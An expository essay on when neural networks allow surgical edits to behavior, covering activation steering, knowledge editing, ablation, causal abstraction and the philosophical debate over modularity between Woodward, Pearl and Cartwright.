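# When neural networks are modular enough for surgical edits to behavior

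## Ways to edit a network, and what a surgical edit would achieve

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training runs the network on examples and adjusts those numbers to improve its outputs, and nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. Developers can change the network's behavior by training it more or by editing it, which means deliberately changing particular numbers in the trained network. An edit is surgical if it changes one behavior and leaves the rest alone. Most research on such edits concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots, and researchers often find that an edit has changed more than they wanted.

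In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had three language models reply to messages, sometimes with an instruction to be concise and sometimes with no instruction about style. One of the three, Qwen3-8B, also judged which reply was more expert. It picked the concise reply only 25.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This effect came from prompting alone. To restore the lost expertise, the researchers then edited an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by adding a list of numbers meant to represent "expert" to its internal computation. The edit raised the win rate for expertise from 28% to 66%, but it lowered the win rate for concision from 81% to 37%, making the replies less concise than ones written with no style instruction.

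It is unclear how much of that drop the edit caused. Cho and colleagues say in their main text that they kept the instruction to be concise during the edit, but the procedure in their appendix uses a neutral prompt. If the appendix is right, the fair starting point is 50%, and the edit reduced concision by about 13 points instead of 44.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner version in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, with an edit aimed at brevity itself. They pushed Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, toward minimal answers. Across the usable range of edit strengths, a judge's score for giving examples fell by 0.92 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the score for showing initiative fell by 0.90.

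### The parts of a network that people edit

Training sets the network's weights, which are numbers that stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns an input into an output, so they change with the input. A typical step multiplies a list of activations $h$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a list of weights $b$, called the bias, to give $Wh + b$. Between these steps, the network applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative value with zero. A neuron is one entry in a list of activations.

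Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is usually thousands long. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens through several "heads" working in parallel, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that, leaving aside some rescaling, the vector after layer $l$ is

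$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}.$$

This running total is called the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the main channel between the blocks. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

The residual stream is a convenient place to edit because anything a researcher adds at layer 10 carries into every later layer. This is also a drawback, because the researcher can't choose which later components respond to the addition.

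A vector with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers have found that a direction in that space can represent a concept or a behavior. Ong and colleagues find a direction by writing about 50 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt expresses the behavior and the other suppresses it. They run the model on both prompts, subtract the activations, and average the differences across pairs. Moving the activations along the resulting direction should produce more of the behavior, but it doesn't always do so. On Gemma-3-4B, 52 of the 67 behaviors they tried passed the check for this effect.

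Models seem to represent far more features than they have neurons or dimensions. They do this by giving features nearly perpendicular directions, which researchers call superposition. One neuron can then respond to several unrelated concepts, and a push along one direction is also a small push along others.

To separate the features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the first network's activations. It learns to reconstruct each activation vector accurately as a sum of as few directions as possible from a very long list. People then name a direction based on the texts that activate it. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, from 2024, is a well-known product of this method. The company had found millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and one responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.

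### Knowledge editing, steering and ablation

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a chosen fact. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of changing a model's answer about where Watts Humphrey works from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The common methods pick a weight matrix $W$, usually in a feed-forward block, and replace it with $W + \Delta$, choosing $\Delta$ so that the model gives the new answer when the question is about Humphrey. The change lasts until someone undoes it. It also alters the model's computation for all inputs, since even a question about the weather now goes through the new matrix.

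Steering leaves the weights alone and adds a direction $v$ to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative value reverses its direction. When Anthropic turned up the bridge feature, Claude's replies began to dwell on the bridge. Steering normally lasts only while someone keeps adding the vector, and it leaves the original model unchanged.

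Ablation removes the contribution of a component or direction, often by setting it to zero, so that researchers can see what changes. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) describes a toy transformer with two skills, one of which depended on the quotation marks in its input. Ablating an attention head together with three neurons removed that skill and kept the other. Ablating only attention heads or only feed-forward neurons did not remove it. Ablation usually lasts only as long as the experiment, but zeroing the right weights makes the removal permanent.

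These categories run into each other. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put weight changes and steering into one formula:

$$(W + m_1\Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2\Delta b).$$

Changing $W$ adds $m_1\Delta W h$ to the activations, an amount that depends on the input. Steering adds the same vector for every input, as does changing the bias. Cho and colleagues report in their appendix that they saved their "expert" vector in the model's weights as a bias, which made their steering edit permanent. Ablation can also be a special case of steering. Uddin and colleagues proved that, in a network with one hidden layer, pushing a neuron down so far that it never rises above zero on any allowed input gives the same function as deleting it. To know what an edit does, one therefore needs more than the name of the method; one needs to know what the edit adds to or removes from the activations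 on a given input, and for how many runs it stays in place.

### What makes an edit surgical

The target behavior is the behavior that an edit is meant to change. A collateral effect is a change in any behavior that the edit was not meant to change. A surgical edit changes the target behavior with collateral effects below a stated size, over a stated set of behaviors and inputs. In symbols, let $s_j(x)$ be the score for behavior $j$ on input $x$ before the edit and $s'_j(x)$ the score after it. The claim is that the target changed as intended and that

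$$|s'_j(x) - s_j(x)| \le \varepsilon$$

for every other behavior $j$ on the list and every input $x$ in the set. (Someone might settle for a small average over the inputs, which is a weaker claim.) An edit can be surgical for one list, input set and tolerance $\varepsilon$ and not for another, and a claim that leaves any of them out is one that nobody can check.

The list of behaviors matters because behaviors overlap in meaning. Ong and colleagues define a minimal answer as one that sticks to what the user directly asked, and initiative as volunteering suggestions the user did not ask for. A model can hardly give more minimal answers without showing less initiative. Whether the lost initiative counts as damage depends on what the user wants held fixed, so no measurement can settle it. For someone who wants short replies from a phone assistant, losing initiative was more or less the point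 of the edit, but a programmer who counts on the model to mention an unrelated bug would call it damage.

Uddin and colleagues treat removal and preservation as claims about named skills over named regions of input. They proved that a finite test cannot establish removal over a continuous region, because any finite set of test points leaves gaps. Three neurons can together produce a spike that rises inside one gap and is exactly zero outside it, so a network can keep the skill within that gap and still pass every test. In their example, an edit passed at all 40,401 points of a grid while the skill survived in a strip 0.0006 wide. Ordinary training also produced such cases in three of 160 small models, with the skill surviving in less than about 1.5 millionths of the input space.

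The theorem covers deterministic tests that only look at outputs, not random testing or methods that inspect the weights. The experiments used tiny networks and skills that a program can define exactly, unlike "gives harmful advice". The practical point still carries over. A pocket of inputs that small hardly matters if inputs arrive at random, but it matters a great deal if people are looking for it, as they do when they try to get around a chatbot's safety training. Anyone who calls an edit surgical should say which of these situations they mean.

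The tolerance is easy to overlook when a test gives only pass or fail. One common check on the Humphrey edit is to prompt the model about Mike, who also works at the Illinois Institute. The edit passes if the model still gives the Illinois answer a higher probability than the Massachusetts one. It would pass even if the probability of the Illinois answer fell from 90% to 40% while that of the Massachusetts answer rose to 10%. Liu and colleagues propose measuring how much the edit changes the model's whole distribution over next tokens. That change is almost never exactly zero after the weights are modified, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable.

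The toy transformer with the quotation marks raises the same issue. Its second skill survived the ablation, and the proof of this covers every input in the region. The edit was surgical if judged only by right answers, but it reduced the amount of input noise the skill could provably withstand from 0.034 to 0.013.

### Why people want surgical edits

The most common reason to edit a network is to correct a fact. A model's training data goes out of date, and some of it was wrong to begin with, but retraining a large model to update one person's employer is far too expensive. An edit loses that saving if it damages other facts and someone has to find the damage.

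Another reason to edit a network is to remove a harmful tendency. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) built on the idea behind the bridge demonstration and tested whether turning features up or down could reduce social bias in Claude. Others hope to delete a dangerous skill or make a model refuse a class of requests. A side effect can defeat the purpose of such an edit, for instance if it makes a model less biased but also more willing to help with a crime.

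Researchers also edit networks to test hypotheses about how they work. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, explain why observation alone is too weak for this. Researchers can often train a small classifier to recover some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations, but that does not show that the model uses the property. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, even though the word does nothing in the pond. The better test is to change the activations and see whether the output changes. This test rests on an idea from the philosophy of causation, roughly that one thing directly causes another if some change to the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed.

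Collateral effects matter more when an edit is meant to test a hypothesis about what one component does. If the edit also disturbed five other things inside the network, any of them could have changed the output, so the experiment is poor evidence for the hypothesis. A developer who only wants a less biased chatbot can accept small collateral effects if the edit reduces the bias.

Both of them depend on the network's internal structure, which neither of them chose. In the toy transformer, Uddin and colleagues searched the heads and neurons and found a small group they could switch off to remove one skill and keep the other. A similar search of a standard transformer found no separable group, so they had to block attention at particular positions in the text instead. Perhaps that network had no such group, or perhaps it had one and the search missed it by taking the best-looking step each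 time. What must be true of a network's internals for a surgical edit to exist, and what more must be true for anyone to find it?

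## What counts as an intervention inside a network

An edit may reach the output by several routes at once. The interventionist account of causation deals with this problem by defining an intervention on X as a change to X that can affect Y only through X. On this account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer to explain why the restriction matters. Low air pressure lowers the barometer's reading and brings storms, so low readings and storms go together. Moving the needle by hand does not change the weather. But if the person moving it first checks the air pressure and sets the needle to match, storms will follow low readings just as reliably, and anyone who watched only the needle and the sky would conclude that the needle causes storms.

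A neuron that is active whenever a model replies in French may not cause the model to use French, since the French prompt might cause both the activity and the reply. A proper test switches the neuron on during an English prompt without changing anything else that affects the language of the reply.

### One equation per variable

The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes a causal system with one equation for each variable:

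$$X_i = F_i(Pa_i, U_i).$$

Here $Pa_i$ stands for the direct causes of $X_i$ in the model, and $U_i$ for everything the model leaves out. To intervene on $X_i$, Pearl replaces its equation with $X_i = x$ and leaves all the other equations unchanged. The notation for this intervention, $do(X_i = x)$, distinguishes setting a value from observing it. The probability $P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low reading})$ is higher than $P(\text{storm})$, but $P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low reading}))$ equals $P(\text{storm})$, because the new equation sets the needle regardless of the air pressure.

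Replacing one equation and keeping the rest makes sense only if each equation describes a separate mechanism that can change while the others stay the same. This property is called modularity, and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright denies that causal systems have it in general.

Neural networks do have it, at least at the level of neurons. Take a network with three layers: three inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Its structural causal model, meaning its list of equations in Pearl's style, is

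$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_{11}x_1 + w_{12}x_2 + w_{13}x_3 + b_1)$$

$$h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_{21}x_1 + w_{22}x_2 + w_{23}x_3 + b_2)$$

$$y = u_1h_1 + u_2h_2 + c,$$

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative values with zero. There are no $U$ terms, since nothing outside the network affects the result. To intervene on $h_1$, a programmer overwrites its value while the network runs, which swaps the first line for, say, $h_1 = 9$. The value of $y$ may change, because $h_1$ is one of its causes, but the rule for computing $y$ doesn't. Neither does the rule for $h_2$.

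The same goes for a network with billions of neurons. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and set these variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. Changing weights is slightly messier. A transformer uses the same matrix for every token, so changing the matrix replaces equations at every position in the text at once.

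### Woodward's four conditions

Pearl's procedure describes the system after the change, while the philosopher James Woodward lists conditions that the change itself must meet. Here $I$ is the edit, $X$ is the activation it targets, and $Y$ is the behavior of interest. The conditions, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, carry over to networks as follows.

- M1: $I$ must be the only cause of $X$. While the edit is on, the activation gets its value from the researcher, and the earlier layers have no say in it.
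- M2: $I$ must not cause $Y$ by a route that avoids $X$. The standard example is a useless drug that helps patients because taking a pill raises their hopes. In a network, a vector meant to act through an "expert" feature would break this condition if it also made long words more likely by some other path.
- M3: $I$ must not itself be the effect of something that causes $Y$ by a route that avoids $X$. Suppose a developer steers a model toward refusing, but only when a filter flags the prompt as harmful. Harmful prompts would have produced more refusals anyway, so comparing steered replies with unsteered ones exaggerates the effect of the steering.
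- M4: $I$ must leave all other causes of $Y$ at their old values, apart from those that lie between $X$ and $Y$. The prompt and the other activations have to stay put. The test of the "expert" vector by Cho and colleagues breaks this condition if their appendix is right, because they would have dropped the instruction to be concise at the same moment as they added the vector.

The last three conditions involve $Y$, so an edit can be a proper intervention with respect to one behavior but not another.

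The conditions can seem circular because they use the word "cause" to explain causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the account can't reduce causation to something else. But a researcher can check the conditions without already knowing whether $X$ causes $Y$, so an experiment can still be informative. The check is easy for a single neuron because the code shows every connection.

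### Setting a value and shifting it

M1 is stricter than a lot of practice. In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines distinguish hard interventions, which cut a variable off from its usual causes, from soft ones, which change how the variable depends on those causes without removing their influence. Assigning people an income at random is a hard intervention. Giving everyone an extra $10,000 a year is a soft one, because education and family background still affect each person's income.

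Edits to networks fall on both sides of this line. One of them, patching, copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. In the table, $f$ is the original rule for computing an activation $h$ from the earlier layers.

| Edit | New equation for the activation | Do earlier layers still affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | $h$ = value from another run | No |
| Ablation | $h = 0$ | No |
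| Steering | $h = f(\text{earlier layers}) + \alpha v$ | Yes |
| Weight edit | $h = f_{\text{new}}(\text{earlier layers})$ | Yes |

Patching and ablation are hard interventions on whatever they overwrite. Ablating a single direction overwrites only the component along that direction, and the rest of the vector still comes from the earlier layers. Steering is a soft intervention because it adds a vector to the activation the earlier layers computed, without replacing it. A weight edit replaces the old mechanism with a new one. Many definitions count that as soft too, but predicting a weight edit's effect on a new prompt requires knowing what the new mechanism computes there.

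Steering breaks M1, but this matters fairly little in a network. For Eberhardt and Scheines, the drawback of a soft intervention is that common causes keep operating. If social status affects both income and health, the two will stay correlated after the $10,000 arrives, whether or not money improves health. Someone studying a network can mostly avoid this problem, because the common cause of all the activations is the input, and the researcher can run the same input with and without steering. Any difference in the output then comes from the added vector. M2 and M4 are the greater concern, because they are about what else the vector changed.

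Steering also differs from setting in how repeated edits combine. Geiger and colleagues identify two properties that make hard interventions modular. If two of them target different variables, their order makes no difference, and if both target the same variable, the later one replaces the earlier. Steering lacks the second property. Adding $\alpha v$ twice gives a shift of $2\alpha v$, so two people who steer the same layer without coordinating will get an effect that neither planned. The danger with a hard intervention is that a programmer can set a neuron to a value that no input would ever produce, such as a million.

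### From neurons to high-level variables

People can intervene cleanly on any neuron in a network, but they rarely want to change an individual neuron. They usually want to change a high-level variable, meaning a quantity in a human description of the network, such as whether the model treats the subject as plural or where it places Watts Humphrey's employer. The network's code has no line for "subject is plural", so there is no equation to replace until someone works out which activations carry that variable.

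Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple high-level description is true of a network. It asks for agreement under interventions, which is a much stronger demand than agreement on outputs. A post by Stanford AI Lab explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers correctly. It might add the first two, store the result, and then add the third. In that case the high-level model has an intermediate variable $S = x_1 + x_2$ and an output $S + x_3$. To test this, a researcher uses an interchange intervention, which is patching with a prediction attached:

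1. Run the high-level model on a base input, [1, 3, 5]. It gives $S = 4$ and the output 9.
2. Run it on a source input, [4, 5, 6]. It gives $S = 9$ and the output 15.
3. Run the base input again, but with $S$ set to the source's value. The output is now 9 + 5 = 14, which is the prediction.
4. Guess where the network stores $S$. Record the activation there on the source input, and paste it into the network's run on the base input.
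5. See whether the network outputs 14.

Here is one set of weights for which the guess "$S$ is in $h_1$" is right, assuming positive inputs so that ReLU changes nothing:

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_3, \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

Pasting the source's 9 into $h_1$ gives 9 + 5 = 14. A single success could be luck, so researchers repeat the test over many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which the network and the high-level model agree.

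Now take a different network that adds equally well:

$$h_1 = 2(x_1 + x_2) + x_3, \qquad h_2 = (x_1 + x_2) + 2x_3, \qquad y = \tfrac{1}{3}(h_1 + h_2).$$

The hidden neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 13 and 14 on the base input, and 24 and 21 on the source input. Pasting in only the source value of $h_1$ gives an output of 38/3, or about 12.7, and pasting in only $h_2$ gives about 11.3. Each neuron is a mixture of $S$ and $x_3$, but the two can be separated, since $S = (2h_1 - h_2)/3$ and $x_3 = (2h_2 - h_1)/3$. Setting $S$ to 9 while holding $x_3$ at 5 means setting the neurons to 23 and 19, which gives an output of 42/3 = 14.

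In this mixed network, overwriting $h_1$ is a clean intervention on $h_1$ but a bad one on $S$, because it also changes the stored value of $x_3$ from 5 to 4/3. To cleanly change the high-level variables a person would care about, one needs the right map from neurons to those variables as well as access to every neuron.

Geiger and colleagues state the general requirement as an equation. Let $\tau$ translate the states of the network $L$ into states of the high-level model $H$, and let $\omega$ translate interventions on $L$ into interventions on $H$. Then $H$ describes $L$ exactly if, for every intervention $i$ that has a translation,

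$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)}),$$

where "Solve" means running the model and reading off all its variables. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the high-level model.

Trained networks tend to look like the mixed adder. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, each recording whether the objects in one pair match. Earlier experiments found no groups of neurons that corresponded to these variables, but after rotating the activation space, which means choosing new axes for it, they found sets of axes that did. The usual method for finding the rotation,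 distributed alignment search, adjusts it gradually until the patched network gives the outputs that the high-level algorithm predicts.

### Which variables are the right ones?

There is a third way to build the adder:

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 + x_2 + x_3, \qquad y = h_2.$$

The network computes the total in one step, and its output doesn't depend on $h_1$, the neuron that holds the sum of the first two numbers, $S$. The network therefore doesn't seem to use $S$. The test still succeeds if we take $S = h_1$ and define a second variable, $R = h_2 - h_1$. On the base input, $S$ is 4 and $R$ is 5. If we set $S$ to 9 and hold $R$ at 5, the neurons must become 9 and 14, so the output is 14. The test succeeds on every other pair of inputs too.

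Whether this edit is an intervention on the sum of the first two numbers depends on what $X$ is. If $X$ is the neuron $h_1$, the edit violates M2 because it affects the output by changing $h_2$ directly. If $X$ is the new variable $S$, the edit counts as an intervention because it leaves $R$ unchanged. Woodward's conditions can't decide between these descriptions, because they apply only after someone has chosen the variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes a related point about the equation above, that agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each high-level variable is. To locate them, one must also require that each high-level variable have its own block of low-level variables.

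A sceptic can go further and call the choice of variable subjective. "Helpfulness", for example, could mean answering the question, or answering it without creating legal trouble for the company, and these are different variables with different causes. There is no theorem for choosing between them, so a person has to read examples and judge whether the variable deserves its label, and another person might judge differently.

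I think this is right about the choice but wrong about what follows from it, so it would be useful to ask how much the choice leaves open.

Once the variables are chosen, the results of intervening on them don't depend on anyone's judgment. Some choices of variables are also worse than others by the account's own standard. Geiger and colleagues recall the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. It pecks at a crimson target, but "crimson" is a poor choice of cause because it suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet one. A variable that is too fine or too coarse gives wrong answers about what would happen under different conditions, and experiments can reveal those errors. People must still decide which differences they care about, but those who edit models have to state this anyway when they list the behaviors an edit must not change.

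### The non-linear representation dilemma

The third adder needed only a simple change of variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that the test becomes uninformative if the map from neurons to high-level variables can be arbitrarily complicated. Under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task.

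They assume that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text, that the network gives the right answers, and that it is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. The two most important assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and has some state that leads to each possible output. Under these assumptions, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the activations and label it with the value the algorithm assigns. After a swap, the map can select a state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The map then carries out the algorithm's computation itself, and the network only has to supply distinguishable states.

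Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They tested the Pythia models, a family of small language models, on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. With a flexible non-linear map, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. A version with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet the most flexible map fitted it almost perfectly from the start. Linear maps followed the model's real ability more closely.

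One response is to allow only linear maps, but this assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map would miss those. The dilemma in their title is that a strict limit on the map may hide real structure, but without a limit the test finds structure everywhere. They know of no principled way to balance the map's complexity against its accuracy, and advise deciding case by case.

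In reply, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it is a serious problem. They compare it to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that if any mapping is allowed, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. In Geiger and colleagues' view, a network does implement every algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map would let someone control the network's outputs. But most such maps lack explanatory value, because a good map has to predict what the network will do on new inputs, or after more training, and not only on the handful of inputs already tested.

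An experiment in the original paper supports them. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. An edit built on such a map would be useless outside the list of names it came from. But generalization can't be the whole answer, because in the third adder the map works for every possible input even though $h_1$ does nothing.

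### When linear maps fail too

That adder is a toy example, but real models contain similar cases. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a variable through which the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A competent model of English should have no such variable, but they found one in Pythia-1B using a linear map. In "The man next to the counter", which came with "is", replacing the variable's value with the one from "The woman next to the counter" pushed the model toward "are".

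The trick needs two directions in activation space, one that separates masculine subjects from feminine ones and one that pushes the verb toward the plural. The model may never use the two together, but a map can combine them into a single variable, so that a difference in gender pushes the verb toward the plural. Sutter and colleagues call this variable a parasite feature. They proved that such an invertible linear map exists whenever the inputs form clusters that are tight enough and far enough apart, and that a rotation is enough under stricter conditions.

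The gender variable is harmless because nobody would believe in it, but the researchers' other case is more worrying. One hypothesis from a benchmark for interpretability methods was that Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers using a "carry the one" variable. Rotations alone failed to find this variable, but rotations followed by an unconstrained linear map on two coordinates succeeded. Given 27 + 64, the model could be made to answer 81 instead of 91 by replacing the variable's value with one from a sum that needs no carrying. When the researchers ablated those two coordinates, accuracy at ordinary addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after ablating two random coordinates. The model hardly seems to need the supposed carry variable, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

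Geometry also distinguished the parasites from ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does compute. For agreement, each input lay in the region of the map that produces its correct answer. For the parasites, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output.

Some researchers do not consider such a mismatch a fault. In a dispute over a similar finding, Wu and colleagues argued that an intervention may legitimately pass through directions that later layers ignore, since a real feature can lie partly along them. Sutter and colleagues answer that they object to joining two directions that the model uses for unrelated things, whether or not later layers ignore either one.

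The parasite may be good enough for someone who only wants the model to output 81. But it is a poor basis for editing how the model carries, because it changes the answer without changing the carrying. If asked whether adding 7 and 4 requires carrying a one, the edited model would presumably still answer yes.

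## Modularity: changing one mechanism at a time

Replacing the supposed carry variable changed the sum Llama gave but not the way it adds. Changing how a model does something requires changing one of its mechanisms and leaving the others as they were. A system that allows this is modular. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward hold that a correct causal model should always be modular, while Nancy Cartwright holds that modularity can fail and generally does. They argue about toasters and factories, but people who edit networks face the same problem, since the way a system is built may make two things always change together.

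### One factor changes and the others stay

Goodman-Wilson (2011), in *The Manipulated Mechanism*, quotes a definition that Hausman and Woodward gave in 2004. A system is modular if, for each component, there is some range of interventions that disrupts the relationship between that component and its direct causes and disrupts no other relationship in the system. The interventions have to be of the right kind and not too big. (A hammer would disrupt everything at once.)

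The idea is easier to see in probabilities. Let $A$ be the air pressure, $B$ the barometer reading and $S$ whether there is a storm. The probability of any combination of the three is

$$P(A, B, S) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(S \mid A).$$

Each factor describes one mechanism: how the pressure varies, how the needle responds to it, and how the weather responds to it. Someone who sets the needle by tossing a coin replaces the middle factor and gets

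$$P(A)\,P'(B)\,P(S \mid A).$$

The other two factors are the same as before, so storms are exactly as likely as they were. In general, with $pa_i$ for the direct causes of $x_i$,

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid pa_i),$$

and in a modular system an intervention on $x_j$ changes the factor for $x_j$ and no other. Pearl's replacement of one equation is the same operation without the probabilities.

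Writing the product this way assumes the causal Markov condition, which says that once you know a variable's direct causes, nothing else helps you predict it except its own effects. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) argued that anyone who believes causes can be used to manipulate their effects must accept this condition. Much of their dispute with Cartwright is about that argument, but the dispute matters little for networks, because an activation is a fixed function of its direct causes and nothing else could improve the prediction. The words of a prompt do predict one another, but the condition still holds if the whole prompt is treated as one variable.

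### The case for modularity

The argument in the 1999 passage that Goodman-Wilson quotes has two premises. First, if two mechanisms are distinct, it must be possible, at least in principle, to interfere with one without changing the other. Second, each equation in a correct causal model expresses a distinct mechanism. It follows that one can disrupt each equation separately, which is what modularity means.

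Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, illustrates the first premise with a block sliding down a ramp. Gravity pulls the block down the slope, and friction resists with a force of $\mu N$, where $N$ is how hard the block presses on the ramp and $\mu$ depends on the two surfaces. Greasing the ramp changes $\mu$ but not the rule for gravity. Moving the ramp to the Moon changes the rule for gravity. Friction also falls, because the block presses less hard, but it still equals $\mu N$. Modularity requires the rule for friction to stay the same, but the amount of friction can change.

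The first premise is close to a definition. If nobody could interfere with one of two mechanisms without changing the other, Hausman and Woodward would say that there was only one mechanism. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which Woodward defends in a similar way. If changing the rule for one part always changes the rule for another, he takes this as a sign that the researcher has divided the system into the wrong parts. This is good advice for taking a machine apart, but it is harder to test as a claim about the world, because any counterexample can be blamed on the division. It also assumes that a better division exists.

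Cartwright reports a separate argument from Pearl. Suppose one cause $v$ fixes both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and we ask what $x_2$ would have been if $x_1$ had been different. The answer is unclear until we know how $x_1$ came to be different. If $v$ had changed, $x_2$ would have changed too, but if someone had set $x_1$ alone, $x_2$ would have stayed the same. Pearl always reads the question in the second way, which requires a modular system. Cartwright answers that the first reading is just as clear and sometimes more useful. It can't be used to find out whether $x_1$ causes $x_2$, but in her view this shows only that a method suited to one kind of system may fail in another.

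### The toaster and the carburetor

*Modularity* (Cartwright, 2001) distinguishes two senses in which an effect might be able to vary on its own. For example, $x_2$ might follow the law $x_2 = a x_1 + u_2$, where the cause $u_2$ affects only $x_2$. In the first sense, $x_2$ can vary separately if this law could be replaced by another, such as $x_2 = 5$, while all the other laws stayed in force. In the second sense, this law also stays in force, and $x_2$ can vary separately because changing $u_2$ can give it any value in its range, whatever the value of $x_1$.

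Her toaster is a counterexample to modularity in the second sense. When the toast is done, a catch releases a lever. The moving lever pushes the toast rack and also breaks the electrical circuit. A bolt holds the rack to the lever, so the rack's position $R$ simply follows the lever's position $L$:

$$R = L.$$

The rack could vary on its own only if the law were $R = L + u$, where $u$ is some cause that moves the rack and nothing else. A working toaster has no such cause and couldn't have one. But the lever still causes the rack to move, so causation can exist without modularity.

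Cartwright also describes two more extreme cases. One is a bomb that nobody can defuse. The other is a device that works only in a vacuum. Its builders sealed it so that nobody can get through the cover to affect one step without affecting them all. If causation required modularity, either nobody could build such things or the steps inside them would not be causes and effects. She finds both conclusions odd.

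Cartwright rejects unbolting the rack as a solution because the bolt is part of the design that gives the toaster its causal laws, rather than one of the causes at work in it. A toaster without the bolt obeys different laws. Hausman had suggested that two effects with the same main cause will rarely share every helping factor and every possible disturbance, so there will usually be some way to change one alone. Cartwright objects that disturbances tend to break the link between cause and effect altogether, whereas the change requires something that can vary the effect through its whole range.

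But unbolting the rack does show that the toaster is modular in the first sense. With the bolt out, someone can hold the rack in place and the lever will still break the circuit. In *Causation*, Cartwright gives the carburetor, which mixes air and fuel for an engine, as an example of a device that isn't modular in this sense. One law gives the airflow, another gives the air pressure in the chamber, and two more concern the fuel. All four depend on the shape of the chamber, so reshaping it to change one law changes the others. Engineers design it this way on purpose, because a separate mechanism for each law would waste space and materials.

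Goodman-Wilson thinks there is a way around this. A mechanic could reshape the chamber as an experiment, then undo the side effect on airflow by adding a fan that restores its old value. On this view, modularity doesn't require the parts to be independent before the intervention, because the person intervening may make them independent.

Hausman and Woodward (2004) grant in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* that Cartwright exposed gaps in their original argument, and they rebuild it. They otherwise dispute only her claim that the Markov condition typically fails when a chance process has by-products, as when a factory produces a chemical and a pollutant together. Their reply did not settle the dispute. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, called their proof invalid. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) also found it invalid, but repairable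 with a different statement of modularity.

Their definition from the same year handles the toaster example better. It requires only some range of interventions that disrupt one relationship, and unbolting the rack seems to be one of them. Cartwright could still object that this describes a different machine, not the original toaster. That is a serious objection to a theory of causation. People who edit networks are trying to make a different machine, so the objection should not bother them, though the carburetor example should.

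### Two behaviors on one bolt

A network's activations are modular in both of Cartwright's senses. Steering adds a cause that can push an activation to any value, and patching replaces the law that determines it. Networks have no equivalent of the sealed vacuum device, since a programmer can intervene on every step of the computation.

Weights are more like the shape of the carburetor's chamber, because every token goes through the same matrix. Two tokens with vectors $x$ and $z$ give

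$$h_x = Wx, \qquad h_z = Wz.$$

Replacing $W$ with $W + \Delta$ changes both laws. If $\Delta z = 0$, the second law still gives the same result for this $z$. An editor can therefore look for a $\Delta$ such that $\Delta v = 0$ for every vector $v$ the model should treat as before. There are many such vectors, and the editor has seen only some of them.

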